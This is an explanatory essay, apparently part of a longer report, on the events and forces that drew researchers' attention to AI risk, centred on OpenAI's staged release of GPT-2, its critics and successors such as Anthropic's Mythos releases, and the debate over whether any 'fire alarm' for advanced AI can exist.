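DeepMind's founders were aware of the risk before AlphaGo. Hassabis had warned Musk about AI in 2012, and all three founders sat on the organising committee for the Puerto Rico conference. In his anniversary essay, Hassabis credits AlphaGo with leading to work on proteins, mathematics and algorithms, but he does not mention safety research.

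The match may have made more difference to individuals. Victoria Krakovna, who joined DeepMind's safety team later in 2016, told Conn in March that AI was progressing faster than many experts had expected, and that fewer breakthroughs might remain before general AI than people had believed. She already knew about the problem, having co-founded the Future of Life Institute, but AlphaGo gave her a reason to think there was less time to solve it.

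## The case for GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced that it would not release the full version of GPT-2, its text-writing program, because people might use it to do harm. The decision raised a question about publishing. Researchers could go back to work after AlphaGo, whether or not it impressed them, but they could not so easily leave this question to others, because they all published.

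The case for GPT-2 as the turning point is that a leading laboratory had, for the first time, withheld a general language model because it might cause harm, so everyone who built such models now needed a position on releasing them. Developers who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could ignore Bostrom's book, but they still had to decide whether to release their models. In a footnote to The Gradient's *OpenAI*, Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher who opposed the decision to withhold GPT-2, called it the first time an AI laboratory had refused to open-source its work in the name of safety. Laboratories did keep parts of their research private, as The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* pointed out, but usually without a public warning.

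### A program that predicts the next word

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. It works through a text one word at a time, so the probability of the whole text is a product:

*P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)*

GPT-2 writes by picking one of the likelier next words, adding it to the text and repeating. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the training data came from 8 million web pages, which the team found by following links that Reddit users had rated well. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor.

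GPT-2's method was not new, but its larger size brought a striking improvement. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 lowered the best *perplexity*, a measure of the uncertainty in a model's predictions, from 99 to 8.6. A perplexity of 8.6 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 8.6 equally likely words. OpenAI had not trained GPT-2 specially for this test. GPT-2 could also translate, summarise and answer questions a little without being trained for those tasks, whereas AlphaGo could only play Go.

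The best-known sample was a news story about unicorns in the Andes that spoke perfect English. OpenAI wrote the first two sentences and GPT-2 continued for nine paragraphs. Hugh Zhang noticed that the animals had one horn in one sentence and four in the next. OpenAI reported similar lapses, such as fires burning under water, and estimated that GPT-2 wrote something reasonable about half the time on familiar subjects like Brexit. Despite such lapses, Lowe (2019) wrote in *OpenAI’s GPT-2* that he was "pretty shocked". In late 2016, as a doctoral student at McGill University, he had searched the output of his own dialogue program for a single plausible sentence.

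### Four sizes in nine months

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 and the smallest of the model's four versions. It withheld the larger versions, the training code and the data. It promised to discuss the decision again in six months, but not to release the rest. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI did not revise its position until May, when it adopted what it called a staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account, describes the process as staged from February, which makes it sound more planned than it was.

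| 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A six-month report and a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A better detector and an updated report |

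(OpenAI at first gave the two smaller sizes as 117 million and 345 million.)

Between releases, OpenAI let four outside institutions study the larger versions. Its standard agreement allowed them to use the model only for approved research. They had to report every four weeks and show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication, though only on safety grounds.

At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people believed news articles written by GPT-2. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of readers in one group found them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Because a person had picked the best samples, Kreps and McCain repeated the test with an automatic process. *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives the new credibility scores, out of 10, as 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91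 for the largest. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. OpenAI argued that releasing the largest model would add little risk because it scored only slightly higher than the 774-million model. The score had risen more with the 774-million model, which OpenAI had already released in August.

The Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre gave GPT-2 extra training on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and found that it could then produce propaganda for each. Such text was hard to detect. OpenAI's best detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, but a detector with that accuracy can raise many false alarms when machine-written text is rare. Suppose a detector is right about 95% of machine-written articles and 95% of human ones, and a machine wrote 100 out of 10,000 articles. The detector would flag 95 of those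 100, but also 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so people would have written about five of every six flagged articles. OpenAI thought a usable system would have to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

OpenAI's staff looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues report that they found people discussing how to misuse the model, but no sign that anyone had built a working tool. The people discussing it showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The team thought that press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussion, so the warning itself may have given some people the idea.

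This evidence is reassuring only about people who discuss their plans in public. The team admitted that it could not easily observe states or skilled criminals, and it knew that several governments had experimented with language models. A few months of little apparent misuse of the smaller versions also could not show that the largest would have been harmless in February. OpenAI had said that misuse or a partner's findings might change its plans, but it released the full model even after the Middlebury result. It did so partly because others could now build such models themselves, so withholding the model no longer offered much protection.

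### "Too dangerous to release"

In its February announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI wrote that it was withholding the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It listed four such applications: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", though most retellings attribute it to OpenAI.

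The stronger wording came from the press. *Wired* called GPT-2 "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and the *Guardian* told readers to brace for "the robot apocalypse". OpenAI's representatives later explained that they had worried about text generators in general and had not known GPT-2 to be dangerous. The Next Web blamed OpenAI for the confusion, because the company's email to journalists was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing such systems.

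OpenAI withheld the full model because people might abuse it, which amounts to saying that releasing it might be too dangerous. The headlines exaggerated by leaving out the "might", but they did not invent the story. Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still put "too dangerous" in quotation marks as OpenAI's own words.

### What the critics said

Two observers, neither especially hostile to OpenAI, described the same split in opinion over the staged release. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, found that academics who worked on language were largely negative about it. CSET, a Georgetown University centre on technology and security, recalled that many machine learning researchers saw it as a deliberate attempt to create hype and a threat to openness, while people in AI policy were mostly pleased.

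Some of the criticism was mockery. Yann LeCun, who had signed the Puerto Rico letter, asked whether people should stop making babies, since every new human might spread fake news. Others suggested renaming OpenAI "ClosedAI". But the critics also had serious arguments.

Zachary Lipton, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, thought withholding the model achieved nothing. TechTalks' *Why OpenAI's fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019) quotes his view that GPT-2 was a "science-as-usual step forward" that any of tens of laboratories might have made within a month or two. In the full post, which Zeus News reproduces, Lipton says he had taken the danger seriously since 2015, when he trained a network to fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he objected to starting the discussion with a "PR stunt".

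OpenAI had partly answered Lipton in advance. It wrote that other researchers could reproduce its results, and that it hoped only to limit who did so first and to gain time for discussion. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University published a similar model that month. Lipton was right that others could do the work, but the public had to wait about six months rather than one or two.

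Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated the cost of training such a model to see whom the delay would stop. The previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, so one ten times the size would need about 80. Renting them would cost roughly $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 after mistakes. A government running a disinformation campaign could easily pay that, but a small organisation trying to defend itself could not. Howard was still glad of the extra time, and could not decide whether OpenAI should have released the model.

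Hugh Zhang argued for release by distinguishing destructive technologies from deceptive ones. Knowing about nuclear weapons does not protect anyone from fallout, but knowing about Photoshop makes people doubt photographs. He thought society had coped with Photoshop because everybody knew what it could do, and that wide access to text generators would make readers similarly sceptical of text. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, replied that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The Cornell result also weakens Zhang's argument slightly, since readers who spotted mistakes often believed the story anyway. However, those readers did not know that a machine might have written the story, whereas Zhang's argument was about readers who know this is possible.

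The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected more to how OpenAI had handled the release. It complained that OpenAI had listed dangers without rigorously assessing them, and had given journalists access to the full model while refusing it to academics. EFF also rejected the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker, waits for a repair and then publishes. Nobody could repair a society's willingness to believe fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. The May update partly addressed these complaints with more releases and access for selected researchers.

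### Did the warning cost credibility?

If nothing terrible follows a warning, people may ignore the next one. The Next Web thought the headlines had already damaged research and misled politicians. OpenAI could reply that it had never predicted a disaster, and that developers should practise caution before a model is dangerous enough to need it. In August it called staged release and sharing with partners a likely foundation for publishing more powerful models, and in November it presented GPT-2 as a "test case" for such models.

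Critics were still citing GPT-2's staged release seven years later. In *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story* (2026), Thickstun gave it as a reason to doubt a new warning, because investors take a warning that an AI is dangerous as a sign that it is powerful. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, accused some of the same people of repeating the routine at Anthropic. Jack Clark, who defended the decision in 2019 as OpenAI's policy director and later moved to Anthropic, had already conceded part of the point. Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) quotes his comparison with financial traders, who can predict an event correctly and still be ruined by getting the timing wrong. Willison adds that by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

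There is less evidence that the episode reduced researchers' trust in OpenAI at the time. In the autumn of 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked machine learning researchers how much they trusted various organisations to develop AI in the public interest (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). OpenAI was among the more trusted companies, along with DeepMind, Google and Microsoft. The survey took place eight months after the announcement, so any serious damage to OpenAI's reputation from the false alarm should have shown by then. The episode seems mainly to have damaged the credibility of later warnings, because sceptics could cite it in response.

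### Why policy specialists liked it

People who worked on AI policy could approve of the staged release without thinking GPT-2 was dangerous. CSET described them as grateful for an attempt to develop norms "even if this particular work was not especially risky". The law professor Rebecca Crootof took this view in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019). She wrote that biologists, cryptographers and nuclear scientists had long debated when to hold back research, but AI researchers had no agreed way to decide. A laboratory can publish a model later if it has been too careful, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

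She also took seriously the suspicion that a company might exaggerate a danger to keep a valuable product to itself, which she called the pretext problem. She argued that the company should explain what its system can do and why it is holding back, so that outsiders can judge whether the reason is a pretext. This works only if outsiders can test the explanation, which hardly any could do in February.

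OpenAI thanked Crootof for comments on drafts of its announcement, and she thanked Clark and Miles Brundage, who co-wrote it, for conversations that informed her article. The policy circles that welcomed the experiment overlapped with those that had designed it. Lowe also had a connection to OpenAI, where he had been an intern, but he wrote as a machine learning researcher and urged his colleagues to stop joking. He argued that students copy the attitudes of famous researchers and that the field needed a place other than Twitter to discuss these questions. He proposed a workshop and a safety checklist for papers.

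### How researchers thought they should publish

In a survey of 524 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, Zhang and colleagues also asked whether research institutions should practise "pre-publication review", meaning a strong norm or policy of serious discussion about the ethics of publishing. Overall, 59% agreed, 20% strongly and 39% somewhat. Researchers who knew more about AI safety or gave it a higher priority were more likely to agree.

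Respondents also said how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. While 84% said that researchers must always share high-level descriptions of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. By most respondents' standards, then, OpenAI had broken no absolute rule in February when it described its method and withheld the model.

On average, respondents thought researchers should be encouraged to share models, so the 22% does not mean that the other 78% approved of withholding them. Respondents could also support a review before publication while expecting it to approve nearly everything. The answers cannot show that GPT-2 changed anyone's mind, because nobody had asked researchers these questions before February. Either the angriest reactions were never typical, or opinion had softened by the autumn.

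### Is misuse a worry about advanced AI?

All four dangers on the list were ways people might misuse GPT-2. Nobody at OpenAI suggested that the model might escape control, and it had no goals in the world or means of pursuing them. Someone could accept the whole argument for withholding it while rejecting every step of the argument in *Superintelligence*. The 2009 AAAI panel had also taken misuse more seriously than loss of control.

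The announcement does connect GPT-2 with more advanced systems, though. OpenAI quoted its 2018 charter, which predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less in future. OpenAI said GPT-2 might be an early sign of this. Dario Amodei, who had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and Brundage, the early reviewer of Bostrom's book, were among those who wrote the announcement. Brundage was also the lead author of a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, to which Bostrom's institute and the Cambridge centre had contributed. Howard considered that report the fullest analysis of the question OpenAI faced.

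For these people, GPT-2 was practice for models that might be far more dangerous. The staged release therefore reflected concern about advanced AI, but that concern came first and was partly the reason for the release. This report traces it back to 2013. The release mainly strengthened a different idea, that a laboratory should consider possible abuse before it publishes a general-purpose model.

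The dispute did not draw researchers' attention to alignment. As one example of earlier hype from OpenAI, Lipton cited its finding that a system given the wrong objective learns to do the wrong thing, which he called unsurprising. The Puerto Rico priorities document had treated the same problem as one of the main subjects for long-term research.

### Who followed the example

Several laboratories followed OpenAI within months, and their connection to GPT-2 is well documented. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built GROVER, a similar program that writes news articles, and at first held back its larger versions. Crootof reports that they did so partly because of OpenAI's argument. AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator no larger than models already public, and Hugging Face, which builds language software, also kept some models private.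 But the GROVER team also argued for releasing such programs, because it found that GROVER was the best at detecting its own articles.

OpenAI's policy persuaded one critic, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had set out to defy it. He trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter version and announced that he would publish it, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. Withholding it did little harm because, as he admits in *Addendum*, the model was a poor copy. Its perplexity on the LAMBADA test was about 109, compared with GPT-2's 8.6, although he had used at least as much hardware. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as OpenAI's smallest version, but thought that releasing it would undermine his message.

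The most direct institutional result was a project at the Partnership on AI, a group of companies, universities and charities. The Partnership held a discussion with OpenAI in March 2019, and in June the two began the project, which was on responsible publication norms. By November, according to Solaiman and colleagues, some members were already trying out its ideas, including the software company Salesforce, which used them in deciding to publish a language model called CTRL. GPT-2 prompted the project, which produced questions and procedures that laboratories could consider but did not have to follow.

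In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, required authors for the first time to submit a statement of their work's possible impact on society. It also rejected four papers on ethical grounds after advice from ethics reviewers. Zhang and colleagues discuss these measures right after GPT-2, as further innovations in publication norms, but do not say that one led to the other. Lowe had asked for something similar in 2019. A link to GPT-2 is plausible but undocumented, and the conference could have adopted the same policy without it, because researchers were also arguing at the time about facial recognition and biased algorithms.

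### From GPT-2 to Mythos

Staged release became a recognised method, partly through the work of Irene Solaiman, lead author on OpenAI's report. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, her 2023 paper, lists it among several ways of releasing a model and uses GPT-2 as the example. The paper also describes how staged release can fail. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, over the internet before releasing the model itself, but somebody leaked the model 12 days later.

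OpenAI soon changed its approach. It offered GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, only through an online service, and when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the public could use it from the first day but could not download it. OpenAI continued to withhold its models but stopped releasing them gradually, from small versions to large ones. Safety was only one reason for withholding them, since a company that sells access to a model has little incentive to give it away. Most large laboratories would probably have restricted their best models even if OpenAI had published GPT-2 in full at the start.

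Anthropic's recent releases look most like the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. In April 2026 it gave a small number of users access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. The Decoder compared this with GPT-2 but noted that this time Anthropic had real evidence of danger. The public got a model of the same class two months later, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. *Behold Mythos!* explains that Anthropic released it in two forms, Mythos 5 and a version for general use called Fable 5, which limited what users could do.

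Anthropic repeated the arrangement on 9 November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Both are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

The documented connection with GPT-2 is that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Clark all signed the 2019 announcement and later went to Anthropic. They probably remembered the experiment, but that does not prove that they modelled Fable and Mythos on it. The methods also differ, since OpenAI gave the public smaller models first and eventually published everything, while Anthropic offers everyone the same model and varies the safeguards. The closer precedent is OpenAI's agreement with its four research partners, who could study the larger versions of GPT-2 when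 the public had only the smaller ones.

By late 2026 some people inside the laboratories wanted to go much further than OpenAI had in 2019. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises an Axios report of 24 November based on more than two dozen sources. According to Axios, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models were safe to release. They were debating whether to keep future models inside the company for good, and whether to train them at all.

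## The case that no single event was decisive

In February 2021, two years after OpenAI announced GPT-2, *AI Development for the Public Interest* still described AI safety as "a nascent research community". The field had no conference of its own, though the main machine learning conferences had begun to hold regular workshops on it. If any of the four candidate events had been decisive, one might expect the field to have looked more established by then.

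People who doubt that any one event was decisive disagree about what mattered instead. Some credit steady technical progress, which gave researchers more to worry about every year. Others credit the people who patiently ran web forums, offered fellowships and career advice, and kept giving money. A more pessimistic view is that nothing before ChatGPT could have made most people react, because nothing had made it socially safe to do so.

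### Steady technical progress

On this view, researchers became worried because their machines got better, and the famous events were only when outsiders noticed. Selman took roughly this view when he linked his colleagues' change of mind to computers beginning to see and hear.

The obvious landmark is AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered in an image recognition contest in 2012. Each program had five guesses at the main object in a photograph. AlexNet missed with all five about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Within a few years much of the field had turned to deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo and GPT-2.

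A technical advance does not necessarily make people worry about AI. Hinton helped create AlexNet in 2012 but did not sign a warning about extinction until 2023. And if AlexNet gets the credit for everything that depended on it, then by the same reasoning some credit belongs to what AlexNet depended on, including graphics processors designed for video games and more than a million photographs that people had labelled by hand.

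Researchers may also be badly placed to notice steady progress. In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks how long it takes for something the whole field can barely do with neural networks to become something one computer science graduate can do in a week. The most common answer he got on Twitter was five years. People at the frontier don't feel this change because their own work is always hard, since nobody pays them to do what a student can do in a week.

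When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale, which suggested that people building advanced AI thought they needed oversight. Google never published a list of the board's members, so outsiders learned little from it. The purchase had a clearer effect on Musk. According to Isaacson, Musk tried to raise money to stop the sale, then joined a safety council that Page had agreed to create, and decided after its only meeting that it was worthless. The purchase seems to have helped turn Musk's existing worry into action, including the founding of OpenAI. For him, it is at least as plausible a turning point as Bostrom's book, which came out six months later.

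DeepMind's origins also make it harder to treat technical progress as a separate cause. Émile Torres spent ten years among people concerned with superintelligence and is now one of their harshest critics. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres told Hendrix (2024) that two of DeepMind's founders had started the company because of ideas they encountered in that community. Torres thinks that without those ideas hardly anyone would be talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything people can. If so, the same small community produced both some of the progress and some of the alarm about it. This argument is more convincing for the companies than for their methods, since AlexNet came from a university laboratory with no such mission.

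The best evidence for a gradual account dates from 2020. In January of that year, researchers at OpenAI reported that language models improve along a smooth curve as they grow. With *L* for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and *N* for its number of parameters, they found that, given enough data and training,

*L* is proportional to *N*^(−0.076)

Ten times as many parameters cut a language model's loss by about 16%, and a hundred times as many cut it by about 30%. In May 2020, OpenAI presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its instructions. This trend gave people a reason to expect further improvement from anyone who could pay for a bigger model, even without new ideas.

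But when people describe what changed their minds, they tend to mention something more dramatic than a gradual trend. Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo's design convinced him that existing techniques would go further towards generality than he had expected, and that the human brain's learning methods were less impressive than he had thought. A reader who commented on his essay had kept Go on a list of things that machines would master shortly before the end, and became "far more worried" when they mastered it. Another reader credited the essay with changing their mind, and resolved to stop waiting for warning signs. None of them described a slow accumulation of small results, but they are a few people on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's own blog posts, so they can't represent researchers in general.

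### Forums, fellowships and donors

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the social effects of technology, kept meeting people who worried about superintelligence, a close-knit group on the margins of academia. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began giving them large sums through a new foundation, the FTX Future Fund. Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton wanted to know how the money would affect the group.

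In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues studied four activities: building a community through web forums and career advice, forecasting AI, doing safety research, and running prize competitions. They conclude that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Recruitment and research strengthened each other. Members then took jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, where they could influence people who had never heard of the forums.

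The study opens with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and takes a job building language models. Ahmed described real recruits similarly in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. Many had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, physics or philosophy. They began with blogs and then read the same few books, including Bostrom's and *The Precipice* by Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher. On the careers website 80,000 Hours, they read that AI safety was important, tractable and neglected, and found job listings. The website is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some people Ahmed met wore the movement's merchandise but said they didn't really agree with the movement and liked the community.

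She thought many of them most wanted somewhere to discuss these ideas without stigma. This may be the best argument for the organisers' importance. In one weekend, the Puerto Rico conference made it acceptable for about 80 eminent people to take the subject seriously, but a student group or forum can do the same for a few newcomers every week without a public event.

Yudkowsky saw how much habit affected giving when he raised money for MIRI in its early years. People who had given one year usually gave again the next, while those who planned to give "next year" often kept putting it off. He began advising students who meant to donate later to give about $5 every three months, so that they would not get used to waiting. The timing of some donations also had nothing to do with AI. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, several gifts to MIRI in 2017 came from people who had grown rich from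 cryptocurrency that year.

The field was also busy in 2018, when none of the four candidate events happened. According to the same timeline, a newsletter, a podcast and a forum on alignment started that year, and Open Philanthropy introduced an annual fellowship in AI. This activity is what one would expect if the field grew mainly through organisers' efforts, but it could also be a delayed effect of AlphaGo or the Puerto Rico grants.

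In surveys of effective altruists, personal contacts and 80,000 Hours have been among the most common answers to how people first heard of the movement. Those answers fit Ahmed's description, but they concern a movement that also works on poverty and animal welfare. A person can also hear about AI risk from a friend, become convinced of it after reading a book, and change careers after trying GPT-3. A survey that asks only about the first step would record only the friend.

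Ahmed and colleagues asked how the community develops and maintains itself, not how much concern there would have been without it. They started with people who had received money from the Future Fund, so they were bound to find organisation. Ahmed considers much of the work speculative and overfunded, and critics have a reason to attribute an idea's spread to the money behind it, just as organisers have a reason to believe in their own programmes. Still, she told Overthink that "the main thing that happened" when AI risk reached the headlines was the release of ChatGPT.

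### Why a milestone cannot be an alarm

Yudkowsky's essay is the fullest argument that people would go on ignoring events like the four candidates. It relies on a 1968 psychology experiment in which John Darley and Bibb Latané had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. When all three people were real students, nobody reported the smoke in five of the eight groups, even after it made them cough.

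Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky. Each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, so they all see only calm people. A fire alarm lets people leave without embarrassment because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. It has this effect even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI milestone can't serve the same purpose because people can always dispute what it means. The first impressive tasks that machines manage tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they mostly learned that a machine could play chess without anything like general intelligence. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was different, but he admitted that he couldn't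 disprove someone who said the same about Go.

He also did not expect experts to settle the matter in time. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One of the predictions was that programs would not reach 80% or 90% on a test of whether they can tell what a pronoun refers to. They scored 50% to 60% at the time, and within months a paper reported scores of up to 70%.

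One reader illustrated the problem with a 20-sided die. Someone who rolls it until a 1 comes up should always expect 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 appears. If the last breakthrough likewise has a constant chance of arriving, people will feel as uncertain one year before AGI as they did ten years before it.

Yudkowsky thought that some events had an effect. He wrote that Musk, by posting about Bostrom's book, had heaved "a rock through the Overton Window", the range of opinions that people can express respectably. The essay is therefore consistent with any of the four events having been a catalyst. But Yudkowsky expected no generally accepted sign before AGI itself, which would rule out ChatGPT as well as anything before it.

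### Grace's reply

Grace (2021) answered that fire alarms don't work this way even for fires. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting among calm actors stayed in the room while an alarm rang. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited until someone in a vest told them to go, then left readily. She suspects that alarms help mostly because they alert people who have not noticed a fire and because some authority has already decided that everyone must leave.

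She thinks that groups normally deal with danger by cautiously comparing impressions. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person thinks it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Fear of embarrassment slows this down but does not stop it. Scientists' concern about recombinant DNA grew this way, from a few people uneasy about certain experiments to the Asilomar conference of 1975, while other scientists objected throughout.

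Each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next, which can make a small event look decisive. Suppose that ten colleagues are privately worried. The boldest will speak regardless, the next will speak once one person has, the next once two have, and so on. One remark then gets all ten talking. But if the second person is slightly shyer and waits for two others, the boldest speaks and nobody follows. An event that emboldened only the second person would therefore appear to have changed everyone's behaviour. A few years earlier, in a more timid group, the same event might have had no effect.

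Grace also said that Hawking's warning was arguably more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo's victory was. Hawking took responsibility for judging the danger, and others could point to him instead of having to judge it for themselves, as they did after AlphaGo's victory. This is a reason to take the warnings of 2014 seriously even if they contained no new argument.

Her reply explains how concern could grow, but gives less reason to think it would grow fast enough. She conceded that this slow exchange of impressions was not obviously up to the challenge of AI. She also doubted that the smoke experiment proves groups are too calm, because three people who can't agree that something is smoke may have good reason to wait. She and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the years before AGI. He expected people to remain about as uncertain as they were in 2017, while she expected both the evidence and the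 conversation to keep changing.

### Did ChatGPT prove Yudkowsky wrong?

In the essay, Yudkowsky had listed what it would take for leading scientists to believe that AGI was imminent. One item was an AI that seemed "pretty smart in interaction and conversation", which he took to mean that AGI would already exist. After ChatGPT came out, a reader of the essay thought ChatGPT seemed pretty smart and asked whether it was AGI. If it wasn't, a sign that Yudkowsky expected only once AGI existed had appeared before AGI did.

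Ahmed told Overthink that many sceptics on the fringes of the AI safety community suddenly became very concerned after ChatGPT's release. Within six months, Hinton and Bengio were warning of extinction. A real advance in AI set off this reaction, whereas Yudkowsky had guessed that a Hollywood film would set off any general panic and that people would then worry about relatively trivial dangers.

Yudkowsky's central claim has held up better. ChatGPT did not produce general agreement that AGI was near, or about what anyone should do. Ahmed herself called the release a "marketing stunt" and thought that policymakers were wasting time on speculative dangers. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as tasks that people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI, and notes that machines managed them all without convincing most people that it was imminent. Even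 people who use Yudkowsky's metaphor have had to decide for themselves when to raise the alarm. In *Pulling the Fire Alarm*, a post from the summer of 2026, a software engineer wrote of having considered it for more than three years before feeling ready. Among the reasons were that the engineer had been told at work not to write any more code and that an AI model had solved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra.

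So ChatGPT was not the alarm that Yudkowsky had ruled out, but it differed from earlier milestones, mainly in who could use it. It ran on GPT-3.5, and OpenAI had already offered closely related models to developers. Viewers of AlphaGo's match all saw the same games, but most had to trust commentators about how good the moves were. GPT-3's users could judge its writing for themselves, but until late 2021 they had to join a waiting list. Grace had noticed that it was easier to ask "have you seen GPT-3 though?" than to say AI seemed scary. A doubtful colleague could try ChatGPT on the spot, and both people in the conversation knew that millions of others were trying it too.

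ChatGPT came close to creating the common knowledge that an alarm provides, but it showed people how well a machine could write, not that it was dangerous. Many used it for homework and did not worry at all. To become concerned about loss of control, they still needed someone to explain why it might happen.

### Growth made of events

All three accounts contrast single events with gradual growth or long neglect, but gradual growth can consist of events that organisers put to use. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) credits "sustained activism" for the attention that safety and ethics received, and gives the Puerto Rico conference, the Asilomar principles and the opening of new research centres as examples. Ahmed's imaginary student reads *Superintelligence* years after its publication because a campus group put it on its reading list.

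Credit is hard to divide between an event and the organisers because their effects multiply. If an event makes *E* people curious and organisers keep a share *r* of them, *E* × *r* people stay. With 1,000 curious people and a share of 5%, 50 stay. Doubling either number gives 100, and if either is zero, nobody stays. Nobody can say how many of the 50 are due to the event and how many to the organisers, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

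Ahmed's own remarks fit this account better than one based on organisation alone. She called ChatGPT's release the main thing that happened, but also said that the subject would not have "catapulted into public attention" without hundreds of millions of dollars from donors.

Some events are still much more useful to organisers than others. Organisers can also pass up an event, as the Future of Life Institute largely did with AlphaGo.

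### Evidence that would separate the accounts

The accounts make different predictions about who should have become worried, and when:

| | Technical progress | Organisation | Hands-on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| When concern should grow | After advances, even those the public missed | In quiet years too, wherever organisers are active | Little before ChatGPT, quickly afterwards |
| Who should worry first | Researchers who know the newest systems | People near a group, forum or fellowship | Users, whether or not they know anyone in the field |

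GPT-3's waiting list provides one way to test these explanations. If hands-on use matters most, researchers who got access early should have become more worried than similar researchers who were still waiting. If technical progress is enough, those still waiting should have become about as worried just from reading the paper. Universities provide another comparison, since all their students heard about AlphaGo and ChatGPT but only some had a local group. A larger rise in concern at universities with a group would suggest that organisers made a difference, unless the groups formed where students were already worried.

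Testimony would be more useful if researchers collected it at the time and asked separately when people first heard of the risk, when they believed it and when they acted. Even then, it would probably understate the influence of other people. In the smoke experiment, almost all the students who had stayed in the room said they had paid little attention to the others there. They said they had taken the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly.

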